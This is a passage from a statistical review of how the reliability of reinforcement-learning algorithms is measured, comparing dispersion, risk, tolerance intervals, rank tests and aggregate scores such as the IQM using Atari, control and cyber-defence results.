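Chan and colleagues argue that training curves are closer to the kind of series in which shocks accumulate. They applied the augmented Dickey–Fuller test to the curves of four algorithms on 60 Atari games. The test's null hypothesis is that a series has a unit root, meaning that its shocks accumulate. At the 5% level, the test rejected this hypothesis for 72% of the original curves and 92% of the differenced ones. They concluded from this that the curves are approximately difference-stationary and that differencing removes most of their structure over time.

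The first figure is evidence against this conclusion. If shocks accumulated in every curve, the test should have rejected the hypothesis for about 5% of them, not 72%. Most of the curves therefore look more like fluctuations around a path. The second figure doesn't help distinguish the two kinds of series, because differencing removes any unit root without creating new ones, so a high rejection rate is expected for both. It is also unclear whether shocks accumulate in the other 28% of the original curves. Each curve had only about 200 evaluations, so the test may have failed to reject a false hypothesis. Neither model fits exactly, and Chan and colleagues note that the size of the shocks changes during training.

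Differencing still has practical advantages over fitting a path. Fitting requires choosing the path's shape, but differencing has no settings that someone could adjust until a favourite algorithm looks stable. It also compares each change with the typical change, which makes sense when the concern is erratic learning.

Using changes between consecutive evaluations affects what the metric measures. If scores fluctuate around a trend with standard deviation σ, and ρ is the correlation between consecutive fluctuations, the changes have a standard deviation of σ·√(2(1 − ρ)). This is 1.41σ for independent fluctuations, but 0.45σ for slow swings with ρ = 0.9. Two algorithms with the same σ can therefore differ threefold in dispersion across time. This suits the stated aim of isolating fast variation, but a low value doesn't rule out large, slow swings. A policy that loses exactly five points at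 every evaluation has a dispersion of zero because all the changes are equal, and only the two risk metrics reflect its decline.

### How often the policy is tested

Long-term risk depends on how often the researcher evaluates the policy, because infrequent evaluations can miss the peak or the low point. On the invented curve, the worst quarter of the eight drawdowns averages −19. A researcher who tested half as often would see either 10, 70, 55, 60 or 40, 62, 47, 75. Each sequence has only four drawdowns, so the worst quarter is a single drawdown, which is −15 in both cases. Chan and colleagues therefore advise against comparing long-term risk between experiments with different evaluation frequencies.

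Noise in the evaluations strengthens this dependence, because the highest score so far rises with the number of evaluations, just as the best of many runs does. Suppose a policy has stopped changing and its measured scores are normally distributed around a constant. The latest score will be on average 1.54 standard deviations below the peak after ten evaluations, and 2.51 after a hundred. This gap comes only from luck in the best evaluation, though it looks like a loss of performance. Using more episodes per evaluation reduces this false drawdown.

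Chan and colleagues' claim that evaluation frequency doesn't bias the other six metrics as long as performance has no cycles seems too strong for short-term risk. Dividing each change by the time between evaluations works for a steady decline, since a loss of 16 points over two intervals becomes 8 per interval. But if shocks accumulate at random, as in their model of the curves, changes over two intervals are typically only 1.41 times as large as changes over one, so dividing by two leaves 71% of the original value. If performance fluctuates independently around a path, the changes don't grow at all and the division leaves 50%. In both cases, an algorithm would look safer only because the researcher tested it less often. Dispersion across time also uses changes between evaluations, so it is safest to keep the frequency the same for all three within-run metrics.

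The window size, the filter threshold and the length of training can also alter the results, so Chan and colleagues ask researchers to report them and keep them the same for every algorithm. On the simulated control tasks, they ran an evaluation every 1,000 steps and used windows of 100,000 steps. Their Atari windows covered 25 evaluations.

### Dividing by the range of performance

Algorithms with higher scores usually vary by more points. To allow for this, Chan and colleagues divide the metrics measured during training by each algorithm's range of performance, from its starting level to its 95th percentile. This turns a spread in points into a share of what the algorithm achieved.

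Suppose one algorithm starts at 0 and reaches about 100 with an IQR of 10, and another starts at 0 and reaches about 20 with an IQR of 4. Dividing each IQR by the algorithm's performance range gives dispersions of about 0.1 and 0.2, so the weaker algorithm looks twice as variable although its runs lie closer together. This may be reasonable for someone who wants to know how predictable the improvement is. If a point has a fixed practical value, such as a sum of money, the unscaled IQR is more useful. If an algorithm hardly learns, its range is close to zero and the quotient can become very large or meaningless.

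After training, there may be no learning curve to take a range from, so Chan and colleagues divide the measure of spread by the median performance instead. The result then depends on where zero falls on the environment's reward scale. If a policy's returns have a median of 50 and an IQR of 10, the quotient is 0.2. Adding 1,000 points to every episode's return would reduce it to about 0.01 without making the policy any more consistent. On tasks with negative returns, such as Mountain Car, the quotient is negative. Publishing the original values beside the scaled ones avoids most of these misunderstandings.

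A different scaling can remove the spread. Bates and colleagues averaged each run's reward over the last 20% of training, subtracted a mean μ, divided by a standard deviation σ, and took the IQR of the results. If μ and σ come from each algorithm's own runs, dividing by σ cancels the distribution's width and leaves only its shape. The IQR would then be 1.33 for A and 0.86 for B, so B would rank as more consistent. Comparing spreads in common units requires the same σ for every algorithm.

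### Low spread with poor scores

An algorithm that never learns can be very consistent. Ten runs that all score 5 have an IQR of zero, and if their training curves are flat, they also have no sudden drops or drawdown. Five of the seven metrics measure either spread or losses, so an algorithm that reliably fails can score as well on them as one that reliably succeeds.

In their cyber-defence experiments, Bates and colleagues compared five reward functions, with 25 training runs in each configuration. The sparse negative reward gave the agent −1 only when the attacker had compromised every computer in the network. Agents with this reward defended the network worst on average, but their dispersion across time was significantly lower than that of agents with dense rewards, which penalised every compromised computer. An agent can avoid the sparse penalty by keeping a single computer safe, so its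 training reward may look steady even when most of the network is compromised.

Dispersion was about ten times as high with dense rewards as with sparse ones, but part of that difference may come from the scale of the rewards, because the formula Bates and colleagues give for dispersion doesn't divide by the range of rewards. Over a 100-step episode in a network of 50 computers, the simplest dense reward can fall to −5,000, while the sparse ones stay between −100 and 100.

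Spread is still worth measuring, but readers need the average or median score beside it. Chan and colleagues report median performance alongside their metrics for comparison, but don't count it as a measure of reliability. Risk across runs also gives some indication of how high the scores are, since ten runs that all score 5 have a CVaR of 5.

### The worst fraction of a small sample

CVaR describes the tail of the distribution, about which a small sample contains the least information. The Atari data that Chan and colleagues analysed had five runs per game, so an estimate of the worst 20% or less rests on a single run for each game. Hugging Face's *rl reliability*, a program that calculates the metrics, averages the worst 5% by default and warns users who supply fewer than ten runs. But with linear interpolation, the worst 5% is still a single run in samples of up to 20.

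Small samples also make the worst case look better than it is. The table shows how many standard deviations below the mean the estimated CVaR lies on average if scores are normally distributed.

| Runs | Worst 20% | Worst 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.27 | 1.54 |
| 20 | 1.33 | 1.87 |
| 100 | 1.39 | 2.02 |
| Unlimited | 1.40 | 2.06 |

An algorithm will tend to look riskier when evaluated with 20 runs than with five, particularly in measures of the worst 5%. Comparisons of worst-case performance therefore need the same number of runs for each algorithm.

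The bias can be larger when failures are rare and severe. B's ten runs have a worst-20% average of 8.5. If a researcher draws five of the ten at random, the lowest score averages 21.4 across possible draws. In 22% of draws, the five include neither failed run, and the lowest score is 60 or more.

Patterson and colleagues found such a case with DQN on PuddleWorld, a small navigation task. About 5% of runs scored very poorly. In one sample of ten runs, all did well, so the sample overestimated the mean and underestimated the variation. Four kinds of confidence interval computed from it missed the true mean. Such samples are common, because with a 5% failure rate, ten runs contain no failure 60% of the time. The only interval that included the true mean, which makes very weak assumptions, was so wide that it covered most of the possible values.

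Patterson and colleagues found that about 20 runs were enough to reflect the variation in this example. That number would be optimistic as a general rule. If an algorithm fails in 5% of runs, there is a 36% chance that a sample of 20 will include no failures. It takes 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and many more to estimate how bad the failures are.

Chan and colleagues use the bootstrap to put confidence intervals around each algorithm's average rank on a metric. If the original runs include no failures, the resampled runs won't either, so a bootstrap interval for CVaR may be narrow and far too high. Rollouts are more promising for studying rare failures because they take much less compute than new training runs.

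### Tolerance intervals

A tolerance interval describes the spread of runs and accounts for how few runs it is based on. Patterson and colleagues define it as an interval that should contain at least a share β of all the runs the algorithm could produce, with the method allowed to fail in a fraction α of experiments. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.05, 95% of the intervals built this way contain at least 90% of the algorithm's runs. As runs accumulate, a tolerance interval settles on the range that most runs occupy, while a confidence interval for the mean shrinks towards a point. After a thousand runs of B in the same proportions as before, the 95% confidence interval for the mean would extend only about two points either side of 74, but the tolerance interval for 90% of runs would still extend from 5 to 101.

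The basic method needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution. The researcher sorts the scores, works out from the binomial distribution how many she may leave out, and removes half of that number from each end. With few runs she can't leave out any. The range from the lowest to the highest of n runs contains at least a share β of the distribution with probability

1 − n·β^(n−1) + (n − 1)·β^n.

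Algorithm A's ten scores lie between 68 and 79, and B's between 5 and 101. With ten runs each, we can be 95% confident only that each range contains at least about 60% of the scores its algorithm would produce over many runs. Our confidence that a range contains at least 90% of them is 26%, and raising it to 95% would take at least 46 runs per algorithm.

A researcher who assumes that scores are normally distributed needs fewer runs. Under this assumption, ten runs of A, whose scores are roughly symmetrical, give a 90% tolerance interval of 63.9 to 83.1. The interval is wider than the observed range because ten runs probably don't include the extremes. The assumption would be wrong for B.

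Patterson and colleagues demonstrated the method with 50 runs of DQN on Mountain Car. With β = 0.9, the interval at each time step has to extend from about the lowest run to the highest. With β = 0.7, it extends roughly from the fifth lowest to the fifth highest. It therefore has to cover 42 of the 50 runs, or 84%, to support a claim about 70% of runs. The 95% confidence interval for the mean was already quite tight, and both bands were much wider.

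They also plotted the run whose average return over training was the median of the 50. Its learning curve fluctuated much more than the mean curve, because averaging over runs cancels out ups and downs that happen at different times. The tolerance band is calculated separately at each time step, so an agent can be inside the band at one step and outside it at the next, and fewer than 90% of agents may stay inside throughout.

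A tolerance interval also does not show how the runs are distributed within it. When Patterson and colleagues trained 1,000 DQN agents on Mountain Car, the mean return was about −425, but most agents ended near −450 and a smaller group near −250. If every agent had scored one of those two values, about one in eight would be in the better group. An interval that covers both groups also covers the nearly empty range between them, and only a plot of the individual scores would reveal that gap.

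## Whether the highest-scoring algorithms are also the most consistent

The algorithm with the best average score is sometimes also the most consistent, but there are enough exceptions that researchers have to measure both. Chan and colleagues found several exceptions when they applied their seven metrics to nine algorithms in two experiments.

| | Continuous control | Atari |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | REINFORCE, DDPG, PPO, TD3, SAC | DQN, C51, IQN, Rainbow |
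| Tasks | 6 simulated control tasks | 60 games |
| Runs per algorithm and task | 30 | 5 |
| Length of a run | 2 million steps | about 200 million frames |
| Evaluation during training | every 1,000 steps | every 1 million frames |
| Test of each final policy | 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps | 125,000 steps |

The paper reports seven continuous-control environments but names only six, both in its text and in its tables of settings: Ant, HalfCheetah, Humanoid, Reacher, Swimmer and Walker2d. REINFORCE is a simple, older algorithm. C51 and IQN extend DQN by estimating the whole distribution of future returns instead of only its average, and Rainbow combines several extensions of DQN. The Atari runs came from Dopamine, a public software package that includes training data.

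For continuous control, a search program tuned some of each algorithm's settings for high final performance, separately for every task. The results therefore describe algorithms tuned for score, and the ranking might differ if they were tuned for low spread. The search also tuned more settings for some algorithms than for others: four for SAC, three each for TD3 and DDPG, two for REINFORCE and one for PPO.

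### Comparing algorithms by rank

Chan and colleagues ranked the algorithms within each task on each metric, with rank 1 for the most reliable, and then averaged the ranks over tasks. Averaging the raw values would be meaningless because an IQR of 50 points can be large in one game and tiny in another.

Ranks discard the size of the differences between algorithms. Suppose algorithm X has an IQR of 10 on each of three tasks, while Y has IQRs of 9, 9 and 200. Y's average rank is 1.33 and X's is 1.67, so Y looks more consistent despite its wide spread on the third task. Average ranks also depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Adding an algorithm with IQRs of 50, 50 and 100 moves Y to third place on the last task, so X and Y tie at 1.67. Adding another with IQRs of 60, 60 and 150 worsens Y's average rank to 2, so X now looks more consistent than Y, although the IQRs of both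 are unchanged.

Chan and colleagues used the bootstrap to show the uncertainty in an average rank. For metrics that give one value per run, such as drawdown, they resampled those values with replacement. For metrics that need several runs, such as the IQR across runs, they resampled the runs and recalculated the metric. The intervals reflect chance variation between runs but not the choice of tasks, so they don't show how the algorithms would rank on other games.

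For each pair of algorithms, they then ran a permutation test, repeatedly shuffling the runs between the two algorithms within each task and counting how often the average ranks differed by at least as much as in the real data. As with AdaStop, the test is guaranteed to limit false positives only when the two algorithms' runs have identical distributions, not when they merely have the same IQR or CVaR.

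Five algorithms make ten pairs, so every metric needs ten tests. Chan and colleagues applied the Benjamini–Yekutieli correction, which limits the expected share of false claims among all the differences declared significant. The Bonferroni correction instead limits the chance of making even one false claim. With m tests, the Benjamini–Yekutieli method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

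p₍ₖ₎ ≤ k · 0.05 / (m · c), where c = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m.

The k smallest p-values then count as significant. For ten tests, c is 2.93. If only one pair differs, its p-value has to be below 0.0017, which is stricter than Bonferroni's 0.005, but p-values up to 0.017 are enough if all ten differ. The paper gives the number of shuffles as 1,000 in its captions and 10,000 in its text. Even 1,000 shuffles can produce a p-value of about 0.001, just small enough to pass the strictest limit for ten pairs.

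### Median performance and reliability gave different orders

In continuous control, SAC and TD3 had about the same median performance during training, the best of the algorithms tested, while REINFORCE had the worst. But SAC ranked better than TD3 on all five consistency metrics measured during training. The comparison is fairly sound, because dividing by the range of performance should affect two algorithms with similar performance about equally.

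After training, SAC and TD3 ranked relatively poorly on dispersion and risk across rollouts. One possible reason is that a skilled policy has more return to lose. A simulated walker that always falls immediately earns nearly the same return every time, whereas one that usually walks for the whole episode loses most of its return when it trips. SAC looks attractive when an agent must learn while doing real work, but less so when it will be trained in simulation and then used with a fixed policy.

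On Atari, Rainbow had significantly better median performance than IQN, but IQN ranked better on many of the reliability metrics, in some cases significantly. The choice of settings probably doesn't explain IQN's advantage, because the settings of all four algorithms were adjusted to match Rainbow's where necessary, which would favour Rainbow if it favoured any of them. The evidence on risk across runs is weaker because there were only five runs per game.

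Chan and colleagues conclude that an algorithm that is reliable in one way isn't necessarily reliable in another. The change in SAC's position after training supports this, but they base the conclusion on the pattern of ranks and don't report a correlation. Five algorithms would be too few to estimate one well.

The ranking of the algorithms was often similar across environments, with some exceptions. SAC's dispersion across runs was as good as or better than the other algorithms' in most continuous-control environments, but slightly worse on HalfCheetah. Someone choosing an algorithm for one task should therefore measure reliability on that task if possible.

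### Later comparisons of algorithms

*A2Perf* (Uchendu, Jabbour and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark based on practical problems, found the opposite pattern for SAC. It applied the same kinds of metrics to algorithms that trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk. PPO was more consistent than SAC during training, but SAC was more consistent once deployed. Both experiments suggest that consistency in training does not reliably predict consistency in deployment, but their results differ on which of the two SAC is good at. SAC's strengths apparently depend on the task and the settings.

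How researchers configure the metrics may also matter. Uchendu and colleagues calculated dispersion across time over windows of five consecutive changes, while the earlier continuous-control experiment used windows of about 100 evaluations. A short window is less sensitive to slow changes in how much the scores fluctuate. On a second problem, placing components on a computer chip, PPO gave more consistent layouts than DDQN, a variant of DQN.

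Tanaka and Mahmood found an algorithm that was both high-scoring and consistent. They compared PPO, SAC, TD-MPC and TD-MPC2 on simulated control tasks, measuring variation by the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs. TD-MPC, which plans ahead with a learned model of the environment, varied least from run to run and also needed the least data. These two results are partly linked, because each run's score is its average return over the whole of training. A run that learns early therefore scores higher than one that learns late, even if their final policies are equally good. An algorithm that always learns quickly avoids this source of variation.

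A larger comparison of PPO and SAC covered 59 tasks with 100 runs each. SAC's results varied less, although it trained for 1 million steps and PPO for 10 million. On five Atari games, Rainbow's additions to DQN didn't make it clearly more consistent. The two algorithms varied by similar amounts, and both varied a great deal on some games.

Researchers who simulate public policy have also used these metrics. *Neetyabhas* (2026) compared TD3 and DDPG with versions that account for uncertainty. The ordinary versions had lower dispersion during training, with TD3 the lowest. The likely reason, according to the paper, is that uncertainty makes the rewards fluctuate. If so, the metric may reflect noisier rewards as well as less stable learning. *Domain-driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a study of epidemic control, ranked algorithms on measures specific to that problem, then added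 dispersion and risk to the ranking. The same algorithm came first both times. This is weak evidence that the best algorithm was also the most reliable, because the second ranking still includes the original measures and would tend to agree with the first anyway.

### Rewards for cyber-defence agents

The choice of reward can affect consistency as much as the choice of algorithm. In the cyber-defence experiments mentioned earlier, Bates and colleagues trained PPO agents in two simulators, Yawning Titan and the more realistic MiniCAGE. In Yawning Titan, the sparse positive reward gave the agent +1 for each step on which the attacker controlled no computers. Another reward combined this with the sparse negative reward, which penalised only the loss of the whole network. The complex dense reward added a penalty for defensive actions to the ordinary dense penalty for each compromised computer.

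The scores in the table are average numbers of compromised computers, so lower is better. Dispersion across time is in thousandths.

| Reward | Yawning Titan: average | Worst 5% of episodes | Dispersion across time | MiniCAGE: average | Worst 5% of episodes | Dispersion across time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 2.69 | 2.87 | 0.11 | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.34 |
| Sparse positive and negative | 2.00 | 2.16 | 0.08 | 1.35 | 2.93 | 0.36 |
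| Sparse negative | 10.29 | 10.90 | 0.09 | 2.77 | 3.64 | 0.05 |
| Dense | 6.29 | 6.60 | 2.33 | – | – | – |
| Complex dense | 6.21 | 6.52 | 2.45 | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.55 |

In Yawning Titan, the two reward functions with a positive component gave the best average defence, the lowest risk and steady training. Part of the difference in dispersion may be due to the larger scale of the dense rewards. Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse rewards produce more reliable training and lower-risk policies, provided that they match the defender's goal and the agent receives them often enough. The agent does not receive the sparse negative reward often enough, because it triggers that reward less as it improves and so has less to learn from.

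The MiniCAGE results only partly support this conclusion. Agents trained with the sparse positive reward had a slightly better average and trained more steadily than agents given the simulator's standard reward, which is dense and complex. But their worst 5% of episodes averaged 3.11 compromised computers, compared with 2.02 for the standard reward. They also let the attacker disrupt the operational server more often, 0.28 times per episode compared with 0.03. However, the attacker gained privileged access to operational computers much less often, 0.33 times per episode compared with 8.12. Which policy is less risky depends on which of these events the defender most wants to prevent.

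The same reward can also be consistent in one setting and erratic in another. In Yawning Titan's largest network, which has 50 computers, all 25 runs with the sparse positive reward found the best possible policy when the attacker always moved first. When the order of moves was random, the best run limited the attacker to 0.94 computers on average, but the mean over all runs was 27 computers. With the dense reward, the mean in that setting was 32, and even the best run lost about 28. A user who could train 25 agents and keep the best would strongly prefer the sparse reward, but a user who could train only one would often get a poor defender with either reward.

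*Less is more?* (2025), an earlier study of cyber-defence rewards, also reported dispersion across time, but calculated it on the average of 25 training curves. If the runs fluctuate independently, averaging them shrinks the fluctuations to about a fifth of their size. The reported value therefore makes individual runs look steadier than they are. Bates and colleagues avoided this by calculating the metric for each run and then averaging the results.

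### Whether better settings vary more

The same question applies to different settings of a single algorithm. In *Beyond Success Rates*, Töpperwien, Mohan and Lindauer (2026) studied offline goal-conditioned learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded behaviour to reach whatever goal it is given. They tried 64 combinations of two settings for each of four algorithms on four tasks, with five seeds per combination. They measured consistency by the ordinary variance of the success rate across seeds.

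For the algorithms CRL and QRL, the results of more successful settings often varied more. For GCIVL, the results of more successful settings varied less on two tasks, a medium-sized maze and a scene with objects to manipulate. The variation was small in all cases, with typical standard deviations of about 3.5 to 7.5 percentage points.

This pattern may arise partly because the variance from luck depends on the success rate. If a policy succeeds with probability p, luck in n test episodes adds a variance of p(1 − p)/n, which rises until p reaches 50% and then falls. CRL and QRL never exceeded 28% success on the two manipulation tasks or 55% in the large maze, so better settings mostly moved them towards 50%, where this variance is highest. GCIVL's settings averaged about 50% on the two tasks where success and variance moved in opposite directions, and its best settings passed 70%. The explanation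 is incomplete, because GCIVL reached 91% on a cube-moving task that Töpperwien and colleagues don't list as showing the same pattern.

The final variances also measure only how far training diverges in the last of its four phases. Every combination started each phase after the first from the same successful checkpoint, so the variances leave out failures that begin earlier.

### Whether steadier training costs performance

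Early methods made learning more stable but slower. Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford proposed in 2002, limits how far each update can move the policy. According to *Non-Deterministic Policy Improvement Stabilizes Approximated Reinforcement Learning* (2016), it guarantees convergence by slowing improvement considerably. But in that paper's experiments, the stability came from randomness in the improved policy rather than from slow change, which suggests that stable learning doesn't always have to be slow.

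Tessler and colleagues tried a more direct safeguard in *Never Worse, Mostly Better*. TD3 keeps two copies of its policy, one that learns and a target copy that normally moves a little toward it at every step. In the modified version, the target stays fixed between regular comparisons. In each comparison, both copies play ten episodes, and the learning copy replaces the target only if a one-sided Welch's test gives enough confidence that it is better, with the threshold set between 80% and 90%.

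With five seeds on each of six control tasks, ordinary TD3 did better early in training, but the modified version overtook it and had the highest average performance by the end. The modified version also had the lowest dispersion across time throughout training. Part of its early disadvantage may come from the test episodes, which counted towards the limit of one million steps. On three tasks, the copies were due to be compared every 10,000 training steps. If all 20 episodes last 1,000 steps, each comparison takes 20,000 steps, so testing uses two thirds of the total.

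The low dispersion is partly a result of the design. Tessler and colleagues evaluated the agent every 1,000 steps, but its target policy could change at most once every 10,000 or 50,000 steps, depending on the task. Most changes in score between evaluations therefore came from chance differences between tests of the same policy. Two simpler variants are a fairer comparison because they also keep the target fixed between checks, but they replace it whenever the learning copy has a higher average score. The version with Welch's test had lower dispersion than both. On sudden drops, however, it did about as well as a variant that reused the target's old score instead of testing it again. A lucky old score is harder to exceed, so this variant may have changed its policy less often.

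Changes that steady training by preventing failed runs can also raise the average score. Bjorck and colleagues' changes to the network reduced the spread and raised the average on the walking task, whereas spectral normalisation reduced both. If algorithm B's two failed runs had scored 90 instead of 5 and 12, its standard deviation would fall from 36.5 to 11.7 and its mean would rise from 74 to 90.3.

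## Combining scores from many tasks

The Atari 100k benchmark has 26 games, so ten runs on each produce 260 scores. Papers usually condense these into one or two numbers. The choice of summary can change which algorithm ranks first, and some popular summaries discard the runs that would show an algorithm is inconsistent.

Suppose an algorithm has N runs on each of M tasks, and write x_mn for the score of run n on task m. Researchers first normalise the scores, because raw returns can differ greatly in scale. In HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, success means 12,000 points on one task and 700 on another, according to *Iterative Gumbel Planning for Continuous Control* (2026). The usual formula is

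normalised score = (score − low) / (high − low),

where low and high are the task's two reference points.

### The mean and the median of task averages

The two traditional summaries start from the average score on each task, x̄_m. The mean is the sum of the M task averages divided by M. The median is the middle task average, or the midpoint of the middle two if M is even.

One task with a huge normalised score can dominate the mean. Agarwal and colleagues point to DreamerV2 and M-IQN, two algorithms with normalised scores above 50 on the Atari game James Bond. In a benchmark of 55 games, such a score adds more than 0.9 to the mean, nearly as much as human-level play on all the other games would.

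*Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lim, Sha and colleagues, 2025) lists the average score of four agents on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k. The mean across games is 1.10, slightly above the human level of 1, but the agents' average reached human level in only ten games. Two easy games, Boxing (6.35) and Krull (5.33), supply 41% of the total, and without them the mean is 0.70.

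The median of the same list is 0.67, and it would still be 0.67 if the agents scored a thousand on Boxing. With 26 games, the median is the average of the 13th and 14th ranked scores, so the agents could also drop to zero on their 12 worst games without changing it.

With few runs, the median is also biased, meaning that it is too high or too low on average over repeated experiments. Suppose the true averages on three tasks are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6, so the true median is 0.5. Only the second task is noisy, and its measured average is either 0.2 or 0.8, with equal probability. The sample median is then either 0.2 or 0.6, so its expected value is 0.4. The bias is downward because the median can rise only to 0.6 but can fall as far as 0.1. If the closer neighbour were below the middle task instead, the bias would be upward, so two algorithms in the same comparison can have opposite biases. The mean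 is unbiased because errors in the task averages cancel in expectation.

Agarwal and colleagues measured this bias by repeatedly drawing small samples from 100 runs per game. For SPR, an algorithm that also trains its network to predict its own future representations of the game, the expected median differed by about 0.05 between 3 runs and 100. The difference between 5 runs and 100 was still 0.03, so comparing a method run 5 times with one run 100 times could introduce an error more than a third as large as SPR's average lead of 0.08 over a rival.

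### Metrics that use individual runs

The interquartile mean (IQM) pools the scores of all runs on all tasks, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. If x₍₁₎ ≤ x₍₂₎ ≤ … are the M·N sorted scores and k is a quarter of M·N, rounded down, then

IQM = ( x₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + x₍MN−k₎ ) / (MN − 2k).

The interquartile mean (IQM) has little bias. For SPR, its expected value differed by only 0.006 between 3 runs and 100. One reason is that the IQM uses pooled individual scores, whose distribution does not depend on the number of runs. The median uses task averages, which cluster more tightly as the number of runs grows, so it estimates a slightly different quantity for each number of runs.

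The choice of rounding rule can matter in small samples. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (Omi, Bae and colleagues, 2026) keeps every score between the 25th and 75th percentiles. *KernelGenBench* (2026), a benchmark for programs written by language models, counts scores on the boundary fractionally. For the ten runs of algorithm B, the formula above gives 87.2, fractional counting gives 88.8, and the percentile rule with linear interpolation gives 91.3. With 260 scores, the differences would usually be negligible.

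The optimality gap is the average shortfall from a target γ:

optimality gap = (1/MN) · Σ max(γ − x_mn, 0).

The optimality gap measures how far scores fall short of a target, so a lower value is better. Scores above the target count the same as scores at the target, so a very high score on one game can't make up for a poor one on another. The usual target for human-normalised scores is 1.

The probability of improvement measures how often a random run of algorithm X beats a random run of algorithm Y on the same task. With N runs of X and K of Y, the value for task m is

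P(X_m > Y_m) = (1/NK) · Σᵢ Σⱼ S(x_mi, y_mj),

where S is 1 if the run of X scores higher, ½ for a tie and 0 otherwise. The overall figure is the average over tasks. It ignores the size of the improvement, so an algorithm that is 1% better in every run gets the same perfect value as one that is twice as good.

The probability of improvement can also fail to produce a ranking. Suppose three algorithms have three runs each on one task: X scores 2, 4 and 9, Y scores 1, 6 and 8, and Z scores 3, 5 and 7. X beats Y in five of the nine pairings, Y beats Z in five, and Z beats X in five. All three have a mean of 5.

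To measure progress on the hardest tasks, Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the bottom 25% of runs, again pooled over tasks. The calculation is the same as CVaR, but pooling several tasks changes its meaning, for reasons explained below in the discussion of pooled trimming.

The list of 26 Atari averages shows how four of these metrics respond to changes. In this example, the IQM and optimality gap are calculated from one average per game instead of individual runs, and the IQM gives fractional weight to games at the quartile cutoffs.

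| Change to the list | Mean | Median | IQM | Optimality gap (γ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Boxing score doubles | 1.34 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Six worst games fall to zero | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.45 |
| Twelve worst games fall to zero | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

Agarwal and colleagues argue for the IQM over the median partly because zeros on nearly half the tasks severely lower the IQM. In this example the IQM falls by only about 16%, because the agents already scored poorly on most of those games. None of the four metrics changes much when scores on the six worst games fall to zero, and the IQM and median do not change at all.

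### Why trimming can make an estimate more precise

A statistic is efficient if it gives a precise estimate from few runs. Efficiency is usually measured by the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value. Trimming extreme scores loses some useful information about the centre of a bell curve, but it removes mostly noise from a heavy-tailed distribution.

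For symmetric distributions, the mean, IQM and median all estimate the same centre, so their precision can be compared directly. The table gives the number of runs each needs to be as precise as the mean of 100 runs, calculated from large-sample formulas. The heavy-tailed example is Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom.

| Distribution of scores | Mean | IQM | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
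| Bell curve | 100 | 120 | 157 |
| Heavy-tailed | 100 | 51 | 62 |

The IQM needs 20% more runs than the mean if scores follow a bell curve, but about half as many if they have these heavy tails. The median is less precise than the IQM in both cases because it depends only on the one or two middle scores. Agarwal and colleagues found that the IQM had a similar advantage over the median on real Atari scores. When they compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores they had artificially raised, the median needed 25 runs per game to detect a 25% improvement and 100 to detect a 10% improvement, while the IQM needed far fewer.

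With skewed scores, the mean, median and IQM estimate different quantities, so efficiency is no longer enough to choose between them. If B kept producing scores in the same proportions, then with more runs its mean would approach 74, its median about 92 and its IQM about 89. A user who wants to know B's expected score needs an estimate of the mean, however precisely the IQM is estimated.

### Algorithms A and B under each metric

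The metrics disagree even on the ten runs of A and B from one task. The median in the table is taken over runs, since a single task has only one average.

| Metric | Algorithm A | Algorithm B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 73.5 | 74.0 | B, barely |
| Median | 73.5 | 92.0 | B |
| IQM (two runs trimmed at each end) | 73.5 | 87.2 | B |
| Optimality gap to a target of 100 | 26.5 | 26.1 | B, barely |
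| Probability of beating the other | 0.30 | 0.70 | B |
| Mean of the worst 20% | 69.0 | 8.5 | A, by far |

A paper could report the first five metrics, all standard, and conclude that B is at least as good as A in every respect. Only the worst 20% shows that B sometimes learns almost nothing. The mean and the optimality gap include the failed runs, but B's many good runs offset them.

The IQM depends on how many runs do poorly, but not on how low the worst scores are. It discards both failed runs, which scored 5 and 12, and would still be 87.2 if they had scored 59 or −1,000. Failed runs still lower the IQM because they take up places in the bottom quarter that other runs would have filled. If the two failed runs had scored 90, the IQM would have risen by 5.8 points and the mean by 16.3.

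Failures are even easier to miss in small samples. With five runs, the IQM drops the best and worst runs. If a researcher draws five of B's ten runs at random, a failed run remains after trimming only if the sample includes both failed runs, which happens in 22% of draws.

This trade-off is reasonable for a metric meant to estimate typical performance from a handful of runs, but readers can mistake the metric for a measure of consistency. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) describes the IQM as an estimate that "emphasizes consistent behavior across seeds". That is true in the sense that one lucky run can't raise the IQM much, but an unlucky run can't lower it much either, which benefits algorithms that occasionally fail badly.

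The risk is greatest when researchers calculate the IQM over the seeds of a single task. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for its learning curves, removing the top and bottom quarter of runs separately at each time step. A run that collapses halfway through training may therefore drop out of the average while it performs badly and return once it recovers. Tanaka and Mahmood avoid the problem by plotting median performance beside a separate measure of variation between runs.

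### What pooled trimming removes

When scores from several tasks are pooled, the lowest quarter may come from hard tasks rather than unlucky runs. In this invented example, an algorithm has four runs on each of four tasks.

| Task | Normalised scores | In the IQM? |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.0, 3.1, 3.2, 3.3 | no, all in the top quarter |
| Medium 1 | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | yes |
| Medium 2 | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | yes |
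| Hard | 0.20, 0.22, 0.24, 0.26 | no, all in the bottom quarter |

The IQM is 0.80, the average of the two medium tasks. It would still be 0.80 if every run on the hard task scored zero, or if the scores on that task doubled. The drop to zero would, however, lower the mean of the bottom quarter from 0.23 to 0 and increase the optimality gap (with a target of 1) from 0.29 to 0.35.

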